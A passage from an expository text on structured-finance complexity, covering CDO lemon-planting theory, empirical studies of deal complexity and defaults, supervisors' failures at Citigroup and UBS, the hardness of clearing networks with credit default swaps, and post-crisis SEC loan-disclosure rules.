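The dense-subset challenge was a more useful response, because readers could test their own methods on it. Its author thought the problem was probably hard on average, but that progress was much more likely on it than on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check can also be solved quickly. Solving the challenge would have shown what a buyer could check in a market with 1,000 pools, but it would not have refuted the assumption, which is about how the work grows with the size of the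 problem.

There seems to be no published case of a planted group in real CDOs. Arora and colleagues expected their theory to be difficult to test on historical data, since some traps might stay hidden even after the losses and there is no public record of each firm's derivative trades. Zuckerman writes that sellers appear to have packed lemons into CDOs without buyers' knowledge, but he cites Michael Lewis's popular book *The Big Short*. Abacus shows that a party betting against a deal could influence which bonds went into it, but not that a bank spread its bad assets across many pools in a pattern too subtle for buyers to detect.

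A researcher with complete records would also need to know what honestly assembled pools look like. The model compares the seller's pools with random ones, but managers with similar mandates would have chosen many of the same bonds, so a group of pools could share unusually many bonds without any manipulation.

### Pools that a seller cannot rig

A seller could avoid the problem by designing the products differently. A small multiple of √*D* lemons can push an ordinary pool over its limit, so Arora and colleagues suggested basing the payoff on a different function of the assets that a seller could shift only by adding many more lemons. The group would then be dense enough for existing algorithms to find. The researchers left the details to a future paper and cautioned that the idea applied only to their simplified model.

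Zuckerman keeps the ordinary tranches and instead fixes the network that links assets to pools. The seller has to use a published network, and the buyer only has to check that he did. The seller can still decide which asset goes in which position, but the network has no dense group to hide his lemons in. Mathematicians can construct particular networks that provably have no dense groups, even though checking an arbitrary network for them may be infeasible.

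These networks are called expanders, because any small set of assets is connected to a large number of pools. Suppose each asset is in ten pools, and any small set of assets reaches at least nine pools per asset. Wherever the seller puts 40 lemons, they occupy 400 places and reach at least 360 pools, so at least 320 pools contain exactly one lemon. Zuckerman's bound implies that moving the lemons can change the combined value of a given tranche across all the pools by at most a fifth of the largest loss that 40 lemons could cause it. He also describes networks in which this fraction shrinks towards zero as the market grows.

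Random assignment would be simpler but harder to trust. A seller who derived the pools from a scrambled version of the current time could try many moments and keep the result that suited him best. Using the digits of π would prevent this, but nobody has proved that they would produce fair pools.

The guarantee covers any tranche. It holds even when all the assets depend on the same economy or housing market, as long as they are independent given those conditions. But it requires the number of lemons times the number of pools each one is in to be smaller than the total number of pools. In the previous section's example, 40 lemon classes in 100 pools each give a product of 4,000, four times the total of 1,000 pools. Zuckerman also notes that a mortgage doesn't usually appear in several deals, so the design is better suited to credit default swaps or classes of similar loans.

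A fixed network would leave arrangers less freedom to balance a pool by region or rating. Managers who replaced assets later would have to put each new asset in the same positions as the one it replaced, and could still choose a worse asset. The design also does not address the quality of the loans. If every asset is a lemon, rearranging them makes no difference, and the pools still fully meet Zuckerman's standard.

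## Measuring whether complexity went with worse quality

The claim that complicated deals turned out worse than plain ones is simpler than the one about planted groups, and economists have had more success testing it. They needed a number for each deal's complexity but had no agreed definition, so they counted things that should increase with complexity, such as pages and tranches.

### What researchers counted

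*Complexity in Structured Finance* (Ghent, Torous and Valkanov, 2016) studied private mortgage bonds, mostly subprime. It combined five counts for each deal into a complexity index: the tranches, the groups into which the loans were divided, the pages in the prospectus supplement (the document describing that deal), the pages describing the loans, and the pages describing the waterfall. The average deal had 16 tranches, two loan groups and a 147-page supplement. The deal with the highest score had 68 tranches, ten loan groups and a 391-page supplement.

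These counts measure rather different things. The correlation was 0.50 between the number of tranches and the number of loan groups, and only 0.20 between the number of pages on the loans and the number on the waterfall. Every measure in this field also fails to capture something.

| Measure of complexity | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Number of tranches | Some tranches differ only in when they repay |
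| Number of loans in the pool | A large pool of similar loans may be easier to value than a small mixed one |
| Pages in the prospectus | Extra pages may mean fuller disclosure |
| Payoff scenarios and special features | The underlying assets may be hard to value even if the formula is simple |
| How much one contract differs from another | An unusual contract may be a simple one |

None of the counts measures how hard a deal was to evaluate for a buyer with the right software. Once Intex had programmed a waterfall, an investor could run it whether the description took five pages or 60.

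If complex deals did worse, issuers may have used the complexity to hide bad assets. But they may also have added tranches and safeguards because buyers wanted them or because the assets were bad. If the safeguards worked, complex deals would contain worse loans, but their bonds would be no riskier than other bonds with the same rating. A study could therefore find worse quality in the loans but not in the bonds.

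### How complex deals performed

In *Complexity and Loan Performance*, Furfine (2014) studied about 40,000 commercial mortgages, which are loans on property such as offices and shops, from 334 deals made between 2001 and 2007. Over those years, the median pool tripled in size and the median number of AAA tranches doubled. Loans in the more complex deals performed worse.

Furfine's (2011) slides on an early version of the study, *Deal complexity, loan performance, and the pricing of commercial mortgage backed securities*, describe a comparison that controlled for each loan's visible features, later changes in property prices, the year, and the firms involved. With the total number of tranches held constant, loans were about 1.1 percentage points less likely to be performing in early 2010 for each additional AAA tranche in their deal. About 90% of loans were performing at the time. A higher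 total number of tranches went with slightly better performance, so a study that counted all tranches alike could have missed the link between AAA tranches and worse performance.

Ghent and colleagues point out that Furfine's result alone does not show that complexity hurt investors, because investors hold the bonds and not the loans. Their own study covers 2,050 deals from 1999 to 2007. They counted a bond as defaulted if it had lost any principal by August 2013 or a rating agency had cut it to roughly CCC. They compared bonds from the same year with the same rating and a similar cushion against losses.

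| Original rating | Bonds in default by August 2013 | Extra defaults when complexity is one standard deviation higher (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 37% | 6.2 |
| AA, A and BBB | About 90% | 0.7, not statistically significant |
| All | 71% | 2.7 |

For AAA bonds, 6.2 points is a 17% increase on the average default rate. The published version, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2019), reports an 18% increase and also finds that bonds from complex deals earned lower returns. The effect below AAA is small partly because nine in ten of those bonds defaulted. The overall effect is nearly the same, 2.5 points, among deals by the same underwriter, so differences between underwriters do not fully explain the pattern.

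### Whether bad loans explain the difference

The loans in more complex mortgage deals were slightly worse. The average foreclosure rate was 15%, and a deal one standard deviation more complex had a rate 0.56 percentage points higher. But controlling for the foreclosure rate reduced the effect of complexity on AAA bonds only from 6.2 points to 6.1.

Ghent and colleagues therefore suspect the waterfall, because a complicated one can let cash go to the junior tranches, which the issuer often owns, while the loans are doing well. This can leave less to protect the senior tranches later. They cite a press report about Carrington Capital Management, which collected the payments on some deals and owned their most junior tranche. The company allegedly changed the terms of overdue loans so that they counted as up to date, which released millions of dollars to that tranche.

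This is plausible, but the foreclosure rate is a crude control. A figure for August 2013 may leave out homes that lenders had already repossessed and sold, and it doesn't measure how much they lost on each. If complex deals lost more per foreclosure, that difference would look like an effect of their structure.

Elsewhere the evidence on hidden bad assets is mixed. *Likely and Unlikely Reasons for Selection into Securitization* (Ghent and Valkanov, 2012) found that commercial mortgages sold into securities were no more likely to default than those lenders kept. This makes it less likely that lenders generally used securitization to sell off their worst commercial loans, though some deals could still have received worse loans than others.

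CDOs look more suspicious. *Lemons and CDOs* compared the bonds inside 528 CDOs from 2005 to 2007 with bonds that none of them held. The bonds in the CDOs did much worse than comparable bonds outside them. They had also paid higher interest from the start, so investors had probably noticed some of the extra risk before the CDOs bought them.

### Whether buyers asked for it

Buyers asked for some of the complexity. In 2011 Wells Fargo and the Royal Bank of Scotland were selling a $1.3 billion commercial mortgage deal that included a $583.5 million tranche of five-year bonds. Furfine quotes a trade report saying that the banks split this tranche into three, with average lives of 2.4, 4.8 and 7.1 years, because investors wanted different terms. The split added two tranches to the deal but left the cushion against losses at 17.1%.

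Ghent and colleagues tested whether demand could explain why issuers divided the loans into groups. If each group suited a different kind of buyer, groups within a deal should differ at least as much as groups from different deals. They measured how far the typical group was from the average.

| Feature of the loans | Difference within a deal | Difference across deals |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit score (points) | 7.2 | 20.6 |
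| Loan as a share of the home's value (percentage points) | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| Loans with little or no proof of income (percentage points) | 3.3 | 17.2 |
| Loans under $300,000 (percentage points) | 17.9 | 19.2 |

The loan groups within a deal differed much only in loan size. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought many AAA bonds but wanted only those backed by loans below their size limit, so issuers made separate groups for them. When Ghent and colleagues left out the groups they could identify as made for this purpose, complexity still went with 2.5 points more default. Their test covers only the loan groups, so it does not rule out that buyers wanted the large number of tranches.

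### Whether prices and ratings reflected it

The AAA bonds in the study paid an average of 26 basis points (0.26 percentage points) a year above the benchmark interest rate. In deals one standard deviation more complex, AAA bonds paid about 0.1 basis points more, and bonds across all ratings paid about one basis point less. Neither difference was statistically significant. Ghent and colleagues conclude that investors did not see complex deals as riskier.

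That conclusion is probably right, but the prices alone do not prove it, because all these bonds went through the same housing crash. If each extra default cost a AAA investor 5% of his money over five years, and complexity caused extra defaults only in a crash, an investor certain of a crash would have wanted about six more basis points a year. One who gave a crash a 10% chance would have wanted only 0.6, which is too little for the study to rule out. The missing compensation would be harder to explain this way if losses per default were larger. AAA investors did recognize some risk, since the AAA bonds that paid more also defaulted more often.

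Furfine's claim about prices is weaker in the published abstract of *Complexity and Loan Performance* than in the 2011 slides. The slides report that investors accepted lower yields on bonds from deals with more AAA tranches, and that the yield on AAA bonds was about one basis point lower per additional tranche. The abstract states only that neither the bonds' prices nor the share of the risk that sellers kept reflected the loans' worse quality.

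Ratings did not reflect the difference either, since Ghent and colleagues compared bonds with the same rating. In an early summary of this research, Valkanov and Ghent (2014) reported that rating agencies were more lenient with complex deals. In the 2016 version, Ghent and colleagues made the weaker claim that there was no evidence the agencies understood the extra risk.

*Complex Securities and Underwriter Reputation* (Griffin, Lowery and Saretto, 2014) examined $10.1 trillion of structured products, including mortgage bonds and CDOs, and found that those from more reputable banks did no better than the rest and, if anything, did worse. It also presents a simple model in which a reputable bank may sell complex securities that do badly in a downturn. These results weaken the argument that a bank's concern for future business protects buyers who cannot rely on the price or the rating. The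 sample consists of complex products, so the study cannot show whether reputation protects buyers of simple ones better.

### Products sold to households

Banks' profits are a more direct sign of whether complexity helps the seller, and researchers have studied them in products sold to households. For example, a bank might offer a note that pays 8% a year unless one of three shares falls by half, in which case the buyer bears the loss. The advertised 8% return is called the headline rate.

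*Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) analyses by computer the text of 55,000 payoff formulas for European products sold between 2002 and 2010. Products became more complex over the period, and the complex ones had higher headline rates and more risk. An earlier version (Célérier and Vallée, 2015) also reports that complex products more often exposed buyers to a total loss, earned banks more profit and performed worse afterwards. Banks issued more of them when ordinary interest rates were low.

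This looks like a response to demand for a high advertised rate, not for complexity itself. The bank could advertise 8% when deposits paid much less because extra conditions exposed the buyer to risks not mentioned in the headline. The higher profits suggest that buyers overpaid.

*Product Complexity, Investor Experience, and Returns* (De Genaro, Liberti and colleagues, 2024) also covers buyers, using Brazilian regulatory records on 43,223 products and 150,942 investors from 2016 to 2019. Each product's complexity score is its number of payoff scenarios plus its number of special features. A plain call option (the right to buy an asset at a set price) scores two. A call option with three scenarios and a clause that ends it at a certain price scores four.

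Complex and simple products earned similar returns on average, but complex ones earned 3.5% less once the researchers controlled for issuer, distributor, underlying assets and month of issue. The shortfall was mainly among people who had never invested in shares or derivatives, and in products that banks sold directly instead of through independent brokers. Gao, Hu and colleagues found in *Asset Complexity and the Return Gap* that, in China, the gap in returns between naive and sophisticated investors was about ten times as large for a complex type of fund as for simple funds. These results suggest that complexity most harms buyers who cannot assess the product and have nobody independent to assess it for them.

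### What complexity does to trade

Researchers can rarely change an asset's complexity in a real market while holding everything else constant, but they can in a laboratory. In *Trading Complex Assets*, Carlin, Kogan and Lowery (2011) had 70 students at the University of Texas work out the value of an asset and then trade it. Each student saw the contents and prices of four baskets of securities and had three minutes to deduce the price of one security. In a simple problem, one basket might hold A and cost 5 while another held A and D and cost 17, so D must be worth 12. The complex problems required more algebra but also contained all the information needed to solve them.

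The students then bargained in pairs. The asset was always worth at least as much to the buyer as to the seller, so trading never destroyed value. The buyer and seller each submitted a price, and if the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

| | Simple problems | Complex problems |
|---|---|---|
| Correct valuations | 72% | 31% |
| Share of the possible gains from trade that students achieved | 81% | 73% |
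| The same, with up to three rounds of bargaining | 84% | 73% |

Mistakes do not seem to explain the lost trade. Students who valued both kinds of asset correctly still bid more cautiously on the complex ones. In other sessions, students did no algebra and instead received a clue about the asset's value. The clue was wrong about as often as earlier students had been. Making it less reliable had no detectable effect on the gains from trade.

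Carlin and colleagues think students facing a hard problem worried that the other person had solved it. They inferred this by ruling out simple error and did not measure the worry directly. They also suggest that people lose confidence in their own ability when a task is hard. The experiment was small and used students, but it is the clearest evidence that complexity can reduce trade even when nobody has hidden anything and the assets are no worse.

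Beltran, Cordell and Thomas (2016), in *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs*, asked whether a similar fear could have closed the CDO market in 2007. They started from Akerlof's model. Suppose securities are worth anything from $60 to $130, with every value equally common, and holders need cash so badly that they will accept 80% of the true value. At a price of $80, they offer every security worth up to $100. Those securities are worth $80 on average, so buyers agree to the price. If holders insist on 95%, the price falls to about $63 and only securities worth up to about $67 are sold.

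The researchers applied this to 4,865 CDO tranches, using the values Cordell and colleagues estimated for March 2011. Buyers in the model know a tranche's seniority, whether it dates from before or after mid-2005, and whether the CDO is "high-grade" (holding bonds rated around A) or "mezzanine" (around BBB). They also know the distribution of values among such tranches, but not the value of any particular one. The table gives the smallest discount sellers would have to accept before half the market could trade.

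| Senior AAA tranches | Issued by June 2005 | Issued later |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade CDOs | 32% | 54% |
| Mezzanine CDOs | 16% | 68% |

The discount was at least 45% for all other tranches. CDOs with the same label therefore differed enough that most trade would stop if buyers believed sellers could tell them apart.

It is less certain that sellers could. The values date from 2011, so they reflect a lot of information that no seller had in 2007. Beltran and colleagues reply that it was enough for buyers to fear that sellers knew more. They also argue that dealers who owned both mortgage lenders and the firms that collected payments could see early that loans were going bad. High-grade CDOs from those dealers did lose more on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study doesn't measure complexity. Its connection to complexity is that most investors used ratings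 or copula models instead of valuing each CDO's assets.

### Comparing contracts by machine

Page counts don't measure differences in content. Ambrose, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Information in Financial Contracts*, used machine learning to compare the full contracts of 692 commercial mortgage deals from 2000 to 2019. Their program turned each contract into a list of 150 numbers, so that contracts with similar content had similar lists. It then scored each pair of contracts from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). In a test on a single clause, two Banc of America deals scored 0.015, while deals from two different groups of banks scored 0.55.

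The more two contracts differed, the more their loans differed in performance, even after the researchers controlled for the loans' recorded features. This pattern appeared only when the program compared whole contracts, not single sections. There was only weak evidence that the bonds' interest rates reflected the differences, but their later returns did, especially for bonds rated below the top grades.

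This supports Furfine's finding that deal documents contained information about the loans that prices mostly did not reflect. It does not confirm that complexity was the problem, because the score does not show which of two contracts is more complex or which deal will do worse.

European evidence comes closer to comparing simple and complex deals directly. *Complexity and the default risk of mortgage-backed securities* (Billio, Dufour and colleagues, 2023) found that deals meeting the European Union's criteria for simple, transparent and standardised securitizations had 0.77% lower annual rates of late payment. Like Furfine's, this result is about loans. Issuers may have put better loans into the deals they wanted to qualify, so simplicity itself may not have caused the lower rates.

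### Which theories the results support

AAA bonds from complex deals were riskier than other AAA bonds. At least for a crash, this counts against the most favourable account of complexity, which is that issuers used it to make safe bonds out of poor loans. Furfine's finding on how much risk sellers kept does not support DeMarzo's theory that sellers keep more of the better pools.

Skreta and Veldkamp's prediction that ratings would be most inflated on complex assets fits these findings better, although none of the studies observed issuers collecting several ratings and discarding the worst. Pagano and Volpin's model fits less well because it does not predict inflated ratings and because the riskier deals had longer documents, not shorter ones.

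The best evidence that confusing products earn sellers more comes from the household market. Neither Furfine nor Ghent and colleagues measured what banks earned from each deal, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to professional investors.

The laboratory results seem to contradict Dang and colleagues, who expect complexity to help trade by discouraging research, but the two settings differ. In the theory, research is too expensive for anyone to bother. In the experiment, the students already had the information and only had to solve the problem, so each could reasonably suspect that the other had done so. Complexity could therefore help trade while buyers assume that nobody is researching the product, and hinder it in the same market once they suspect that somebody is.

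Arora and colleagues' theory remains untested, because counting pages or tranches cannot show how a seller spread bad assets across its pools. These studies also do not show that issuers made deals complicated to deceive. Ghent and colleagues think issuers added complexity to make quality harder to judge, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of the underwriters' intent.

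## What supervisors could see and calculate

An investor can avoid a CDO they find too complicated, but a bank supervisor can't ignore it, because somebody else will hold it. The supervisor has to find out who holds the risk in total and what would happen if many holders lost money at once.

Supervisors cannot answer either question by checking each firm separately. Suppose ten banks each own $10 billion of top CDO tranches and have all insured them with the same company, which has $5 billion to pay claims. Each bank appears to have no risk left. If one bank's tranches lose 30% of their value, the insurer pays it $3 billion. If all ten banks have the same loss, the insurer owes $30 billion and can pay only 17 cents on the dollar, so each bank loses $2.5 billion. An examiner could not discover this shortfall from one bank's books.

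### The Joint Forum's inquiry

International supervisors looked for this kind of problem before the crisis. The Joint Forum, a committee of banking, securities and insurance regulators, wanted to know whether credit derivatives moved risk from one firm to another, whether the firms understood the risk, and whether too much of it was collecting in one place. Its *Credit Risk Transfer* (2005) drew on presentations by eleven firms and about 60 interviews, and found no evidence of "hidden concentrations".

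The Joint Forum gave investors good advice. It warned them not to rely solely on ratings, because two securities with the same rating could carry different risks, and said default correlation was probably the most important thing to get right. But its method depended largely on what firms said about themselves. It acknowledged that measuring how much risk had moved was extremely difficult, and it had no figures on who held which tranches.

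The finding may have been roughly right for its time, since most mortgage CDOs came later, but one of the largest concentrations was already growing at Citigroup.

### Citigroup

The top tranche of a CDO was often called "super-senior" because it ranked above other tranches that were themselves rated AAA. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2008), which supervises national banks in the United States, super-senior tranches had produced most of the subprime write-downs reported in capital markets by February 2008.

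Citigroup funded some of these tranches with commercial paper, short-term debt that investors have to keep renewing. To reassure investors, Citigroup's main bank, Citibank, sold liquidity puts, which were promises to buy the paper if investors stopped buying it. Citibank sold the first in about 2003. When investors stopped buying in 2007, it had to take on $25 billion of exposure to the tranches.

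The OCC had about 50 examiners at Citibank and could call on 40 economists and mathematicians with doctorates (OCC 2010). But another Citigroup company, outside the OCC's authority, assembled the CDOs, and the examiners had no direct knowledge of the loans behind them. They considered the puts low-risk, partly because of the high ratings, which stayed high when the CDOs began to include riskier subprime debt. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) found that the OCC knew about the puts but had checked only whether Citibank had a process for reviewing them.

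Citigroup also relied on ratings. Until late 2007, it valued its super-senior tranches from the interest paid on similar, recently issued AAA tranches, according to testimony by Barnes (2010), one of its risk managers. If the market had misjudged all these tranches, Citigroup's valuations would be wrong too.

Charles Prince, then Citigroup's chief executive, told the Commission that he would not have been concerned to hear of "$40 billion of AAA rated, zero risk paper" on a $2 trillion balance sheet, as HousingWire reported. The $40 billion was 2% of the balance sheet but more than half of Citibank's $72 billion in equity at the end of 2006.

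On October 15, 2007, Citigroup told the public that it had $13 billion of subprime exposure. The figure presented to its board was $55 billion, according to follow-up questions from the FCIC (2010). The larger figure also included about $16 billion of super-senior tranches and $27 billion of puts.

After the losses, the OCC examined how Citigroup was valuing the tranches. Its *Supervisory Letter 2008-05* (2008) describes a new model that forecast the cash from each mortgage bond and ran it through the waterfalls. Citigroup discounted that cash to present value using interest rates from CDOs of corporate loans, a choice the OCC found difficult to justify. Some staff preferred to value the mortgage bonds first and build up the CDO's value from them. This method would have produced larger write-downs, and the OCC told the bank to take its results into account.

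### UBS

The Swiss bank UBS held about $50 billion of super-senior tranches before the crisis. It had kept tranches from its own CDOs, and Salmon points out in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* that it had also bought more than $20 billion of them from other banks.

In an April 2008 report on what had gone wrong, UBS told its shareholders that it had typically bought protection on only 2% to 4% of its largest group of super-senior tranches, because past price movements suggested that losses would not exceed that. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed UBS's conclusions and explained that the bank's risk reports left out positions it considered fully hedged. Buying $20 million to $40 million of protection could therefore remove a $1 billion position from the reports to senior managers. UBS eventually wrote off about 43% of the value of its super-senior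 tranches.

UBS would have struggled to look through to the loans because its risk systems had too little information on basic facts such as the year the loans were made. The bank's research analysts did study the loans and gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer.

UBS's internal auditors had told a risk committee that a AAA-rated CDO could deteriorate much faster than other AAA debt. The committee asked for an in-depth study of the investment bank's positions, but it was ready only after the crisis had begun. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken excessive risks to increase their bonuses. UBS added more super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that those responsible thought the tranches were safe.

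### Firms that did their own valuation

Some large firms did much better. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compared eleven banks and securities firms, without naming which did well. The more successful ones distrusted the ratings of complex securities and had their own staff assess the underlying assets. When the market was in trouble, they were more likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out what it would fetch. Some firms had identified the main risks by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge.

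The firms with the worst problems kept valuing super-senior tranches at or near face value while the underlying mortgage bonds were visibly getting worse. Some assumed the tranches' prices would be as stable as those of AAA corporate bonds. The Senior Supervisors Group noted that these firms had more sophisticated ways of assessing credit in their other businesses.

The documents that came with the securities would not have been enough for this work. The FDIC (2008), which insures US bank deposits, warned that CDO investors would generally find it hard to tell whether an underlying exposure was subprime.

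The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they judged the firms' methods, and some firms had avoided losses simply by staying out of parts of the CDO business. Comparing desks within Citigroup is closer to a like-for-like test. According to the OCC, the bank's mortgage traders understood the products, managed the risks actively and escaped significant losses. Other desks at the bank kept subprime exposures without the expertise to manage them.

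Supervisors had a similar gap in their own work. *Observations on the Role of Supervision in the Current Financial Crisis* (2008), an internal note dated July from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, listed what its examiners had missed, including the senior CDO tranches that the largest arrangers had kept. The examiners had relied too much on other agencies to find risks in the banks and broker-dealers those agencies supervised. They had also concentrated on whether a bank could survive a shock of its own, and had not looked enough at shocks that hit every bank together. When such a shock came, each firm cut its lending and holdings to protect itself, and prices fell further for all of them.

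### Working out who can pay whom

Suppose a supervisor had every contract between banks. After a shock, he would still need to work out which banks had failed and how much each could pay. This is called the clearing problem, and it is easy to solve if the banks owe one another only ordinary debts.

*Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) gives a method for finding which banks in a network would fail. It starts by assuming that every bank pays in full, and identifies the banks that still can't cover their debts. It then reduces those banks' payments and checks whether this causes other banks to fail. Each round either finds a new failure or ends the calculation, so a network of 100 banks takes at most about 100 rounds.

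The method works because one bank's failure can only hurt the others. With credit default swaps, a failure can also help a bank that has bought protection against it, so a bank that seemed to have failed in the first round may turn out to be solvent in the third.

Suppose banks A and B each have $5 million and owe $10 million to outside creditors. Each has also bought $20 million of protection on the other through a swap with a third firm that can always pay. If a bank leaves a fraction of its debts unpaid, the swap pays the other bank that fraction of $20 million. Three outcomes are consistent with these contracts.

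| Outcome | Share of its debts A pays | Share of its debts B pays |
|---|---|---|
| Only A fails | 50% | 100% |
| Only B fails | 100% | 50% |
| Both fail | 83% | 83% |

In the first row, A pays half its debts, so B collects $10 million on its swap and can easily pay its creditors. The second row is the same with the banks reversed. The contracts don't determine which outcome is right, and A's creditors and B's creditors will disagree about it. Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2020) call this problem "default ambiguity".

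Sometimes there is no consistent outcome. Suppose a failed bank loses half of everything it has, including any money from swaps. Then A fails exactly when B survives. Suppose there is also a third bank, C, with the same assets and debts, and that A holds protection on B, B on C, and C on A. If A fails, C survives, so B fails. But then A's swap pays enough to save A. Assuming that A survives also leads to a contradiction.

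A bank that fails exactly when another survives acts like the logical operation "not", and larger networks can encode complicated logic puzzles. In *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (2017), Schuldenzucker and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has any solution is NP-complete, so it is about as hard as 3-SAT in the worst case. If failure has no extra costs, a solution always exists, but finding even an approximate one is as hard as the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

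They traced the difficulty to "naked" swaps, which protect a buyer against a default that would not otherwise cost him anything. If every buyer of protection owns enough of the debt it covers, he no longer gains when the bank that owes the debt fails, and a simple polynomial-time method works again.

Later results suggested that the supervisor's task was even harder. In *Default Ambiguity: Finding the Best Solution to the Clearing Problem*, Papp and Wattenhofer (2021) proved that when an authority can choose among several solutions, finding the one with the fewest failures or the least unpaid debt is NP-hard, and so is getting reasonably close to it. In *Strong Approximations and Irrationality in Financial Networks with Derivatives*, Ioannidis, de Keijzer and Ventre (2022) showed that payments that almost satisfy the contracts can still give a misleading picture of a bank's condition. Finding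 payments close to a true solution appears to be harder than finding payments that almost satisfy the contracts.

These are worst-case results, and real networks may be much easier to analyze. With 15 large dealers, there are only 32,768 possible combinations of failures, though the supervisor would still have to work out the payments in each. The difficulty also comes from swaps on the banks themselves, but the swaps inside synthetic CDOs mostly referred to mortgage bonds, whose losses depend on homeowners and not on which bank fails. Once the supervisor assumes a level of losses on the bonds, what each side owes on those swaps is fixed, as with ordinary debts.

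In 2007 supervisors had not got far enough for this mathematics to stop them. They did not know how much subprime risk the largest banks held, which was a problem of opacity. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had studied how well the banking system could absorb mortgage losses but had not made banks test themselves against a severe enough scenario, such as a significant recession combined with a large fall in asset prices.

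### Simple rules and complex ones

Supervisors also have to decide how much capital a bank needs, meaning how much of its funding must come from shareholders, who bear losses first. Haldane and his Bank of England colleague Vasileios Madouros argued in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) that regulators had made this calculation far too complicated. Their example of a simple rule was the one a dog can use to catch a frisbee without knowing physics, which is to run so that the frisbee stays at a constant angle in its view. The Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital, had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010.

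Under the complex rules, banks multiply each asset by a risk weight, and large banks can use their own models to estimate the risk. Haldane and Madouros objected mainly that a model with thousands of estimated numbers can fit a short history closely and still predict badly, and that outsiders can hardly check so many numbers, which makes it easier for banks to choose convenient ones. They preferred to rely more on the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets with no risk weights.

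The next table compares the two approaches for $10 billion of each asset. It uses the main US risk weights from before the crisis and an 8% capital requirement, with a 4% leverage rule for comparison.

| Asset | Risk weight | Capital under the risk-weighted rule | Capital under the leverage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government bonds | 0% | $0 | $400 million |
| AAA-rated tranches | 20% | $160 million | $400 million |
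| Home loans | 50% | $400 million | $400 million |
| Business loans | 100% | $800 million | $400 million |

A bank that swapped its home loans for AAA tranches could cut its required capital by 60% under the risk-weighted rule, even if the tranches were backed by similar loans. The swap would not reduce required capital under the leverage rule. Haldane and Madouros found that, among about 100 large banks, the leverage ratio at the end of 2006 was better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing the banks that later failed from those that survived.

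The usual reply is that simple rules are easier to game. Under the leverage rule, a bank needs as much capital for government bonds as for risky business loans, so it has a reason to sell the bonds and make the loans. The ratio may also have predicted failure well in 2006 partly because few banks outside the United States had to meet a leverage requirement, so most of those banks had little reason to manipulate it.

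Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, studied European banks and found that those with low leverage ratios took somewhat more risk once a leverage rule was on the way. But the extra capital more than offset that risk, so the banks became safer overall. The current Basel rules use both a leverage ratio and a risk-weighted capital ratio, so a bank that games one still has to satisfy the other.

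UBS's detailed risk model treated super-senior tranches as adding almost no risk, and most of the bank's business lines had no cap on the face value of their holdings. A cap would only have required UBS to add up what it owned, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought it would have compensated for the model's weakness.

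## Rules for disclosing and verifying the loans

After the crisis, US lawmakers and the SEC tried to make it easier for investors to check the loans in a pool. How much information an investor receives depends on how the issuer sells the bonds. Some of the most demanding rules apply only to registered offerings, in which the issuer files a prospectus with the SEC and can sell to anyone. In a private placement, the issuer skips registration and sells only to large institutions, usually under an exemption called Rule 144A.

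### Reviewing the pool and publishing the findings

Rule 193 (*Review of underlying assets in asset-backed securities transactions*) requires the issuer of a registered deal to review the pool of loans or hire someone to do it. The review must give "reasonable assurance" that the prospectus describes the loans accurately in all material respects. A companion rule requires the prospectus to describe any loans that did not meet the stated guidelines and to name the firm that decided to include them. Before 2008, buyers had no such account of the loans that banks had included by waiving the guidelines.

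Rule 193 sets no minimum sample size. It concerns the accuracy of the prospectus's description of the loans, not their quality, so an issuer could sell a very bad pool and still comply, as long as the prospectus made clear how bad it was.

Rule 15Ga-2 requires the issuer or underwriter of a rated deal to publish the findings of any outside due diligence report at least five business days before the first sale. This gives investors the kind of findings that Clayton had reported only to its clients. The rule covers private placements as well as registered deals (Alston & Bird, 2014).

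Some commenters wanted the rule to cover only reports that the issuer had given to a rating agency. The SEC refused, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Adopts Rules Regarding Third Party Due Diligence Reports*. Under their version, an issuer could have kept a bad report private by not showing it to the agencies.

Under Rule 17g-10, the reviewer must also sign a form describing its work and findings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cadwalader discusses Third-Party Due Diligence Reports for Asset-Backed Securities* (2014) explains that the rating agency has to publish this form with its rating. An agency that gives a high rating despite poor findings therefore has to publish both. Before these rules took effect in June 2015, a rating report might give the findings a few paragraphs, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Due Diligence Providers for MBS and ABS Prepare for Increased Transparency, Liability*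 (2015).

An issuer that hires no outside reviewer has no findings to publish. In the mortgage market, the rating agencies mostly prevent this by expecting an outside review before they rate a deal. They usually want every loan reviewed if the lender lacks a long record, but may accept a sample from an established lender. Reviewers of private mortgage deals now often check every loan file, whereas before 2008 they typically checked 10% to 20%. Sampling has returned for some pools of loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could have bought.

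Reviewers grade each loan they check from A to D for its credit, its compliance with lending law and the value of the property. Issuers generally drop loans with serious defects before the sale, so a pool full of A and B grades does not show that the lender makes few bad loans. But if reviewers check every file, dropping the loans that fail removes the seriously defective loans from the whole pool.

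### Data on each loan

Averages for a pool can hide the riskiest loans. Suppose they show that half the borrowers made small down payments and that half gave no proof of income. The share of loans with both problems could still be anything from zero to 50%.

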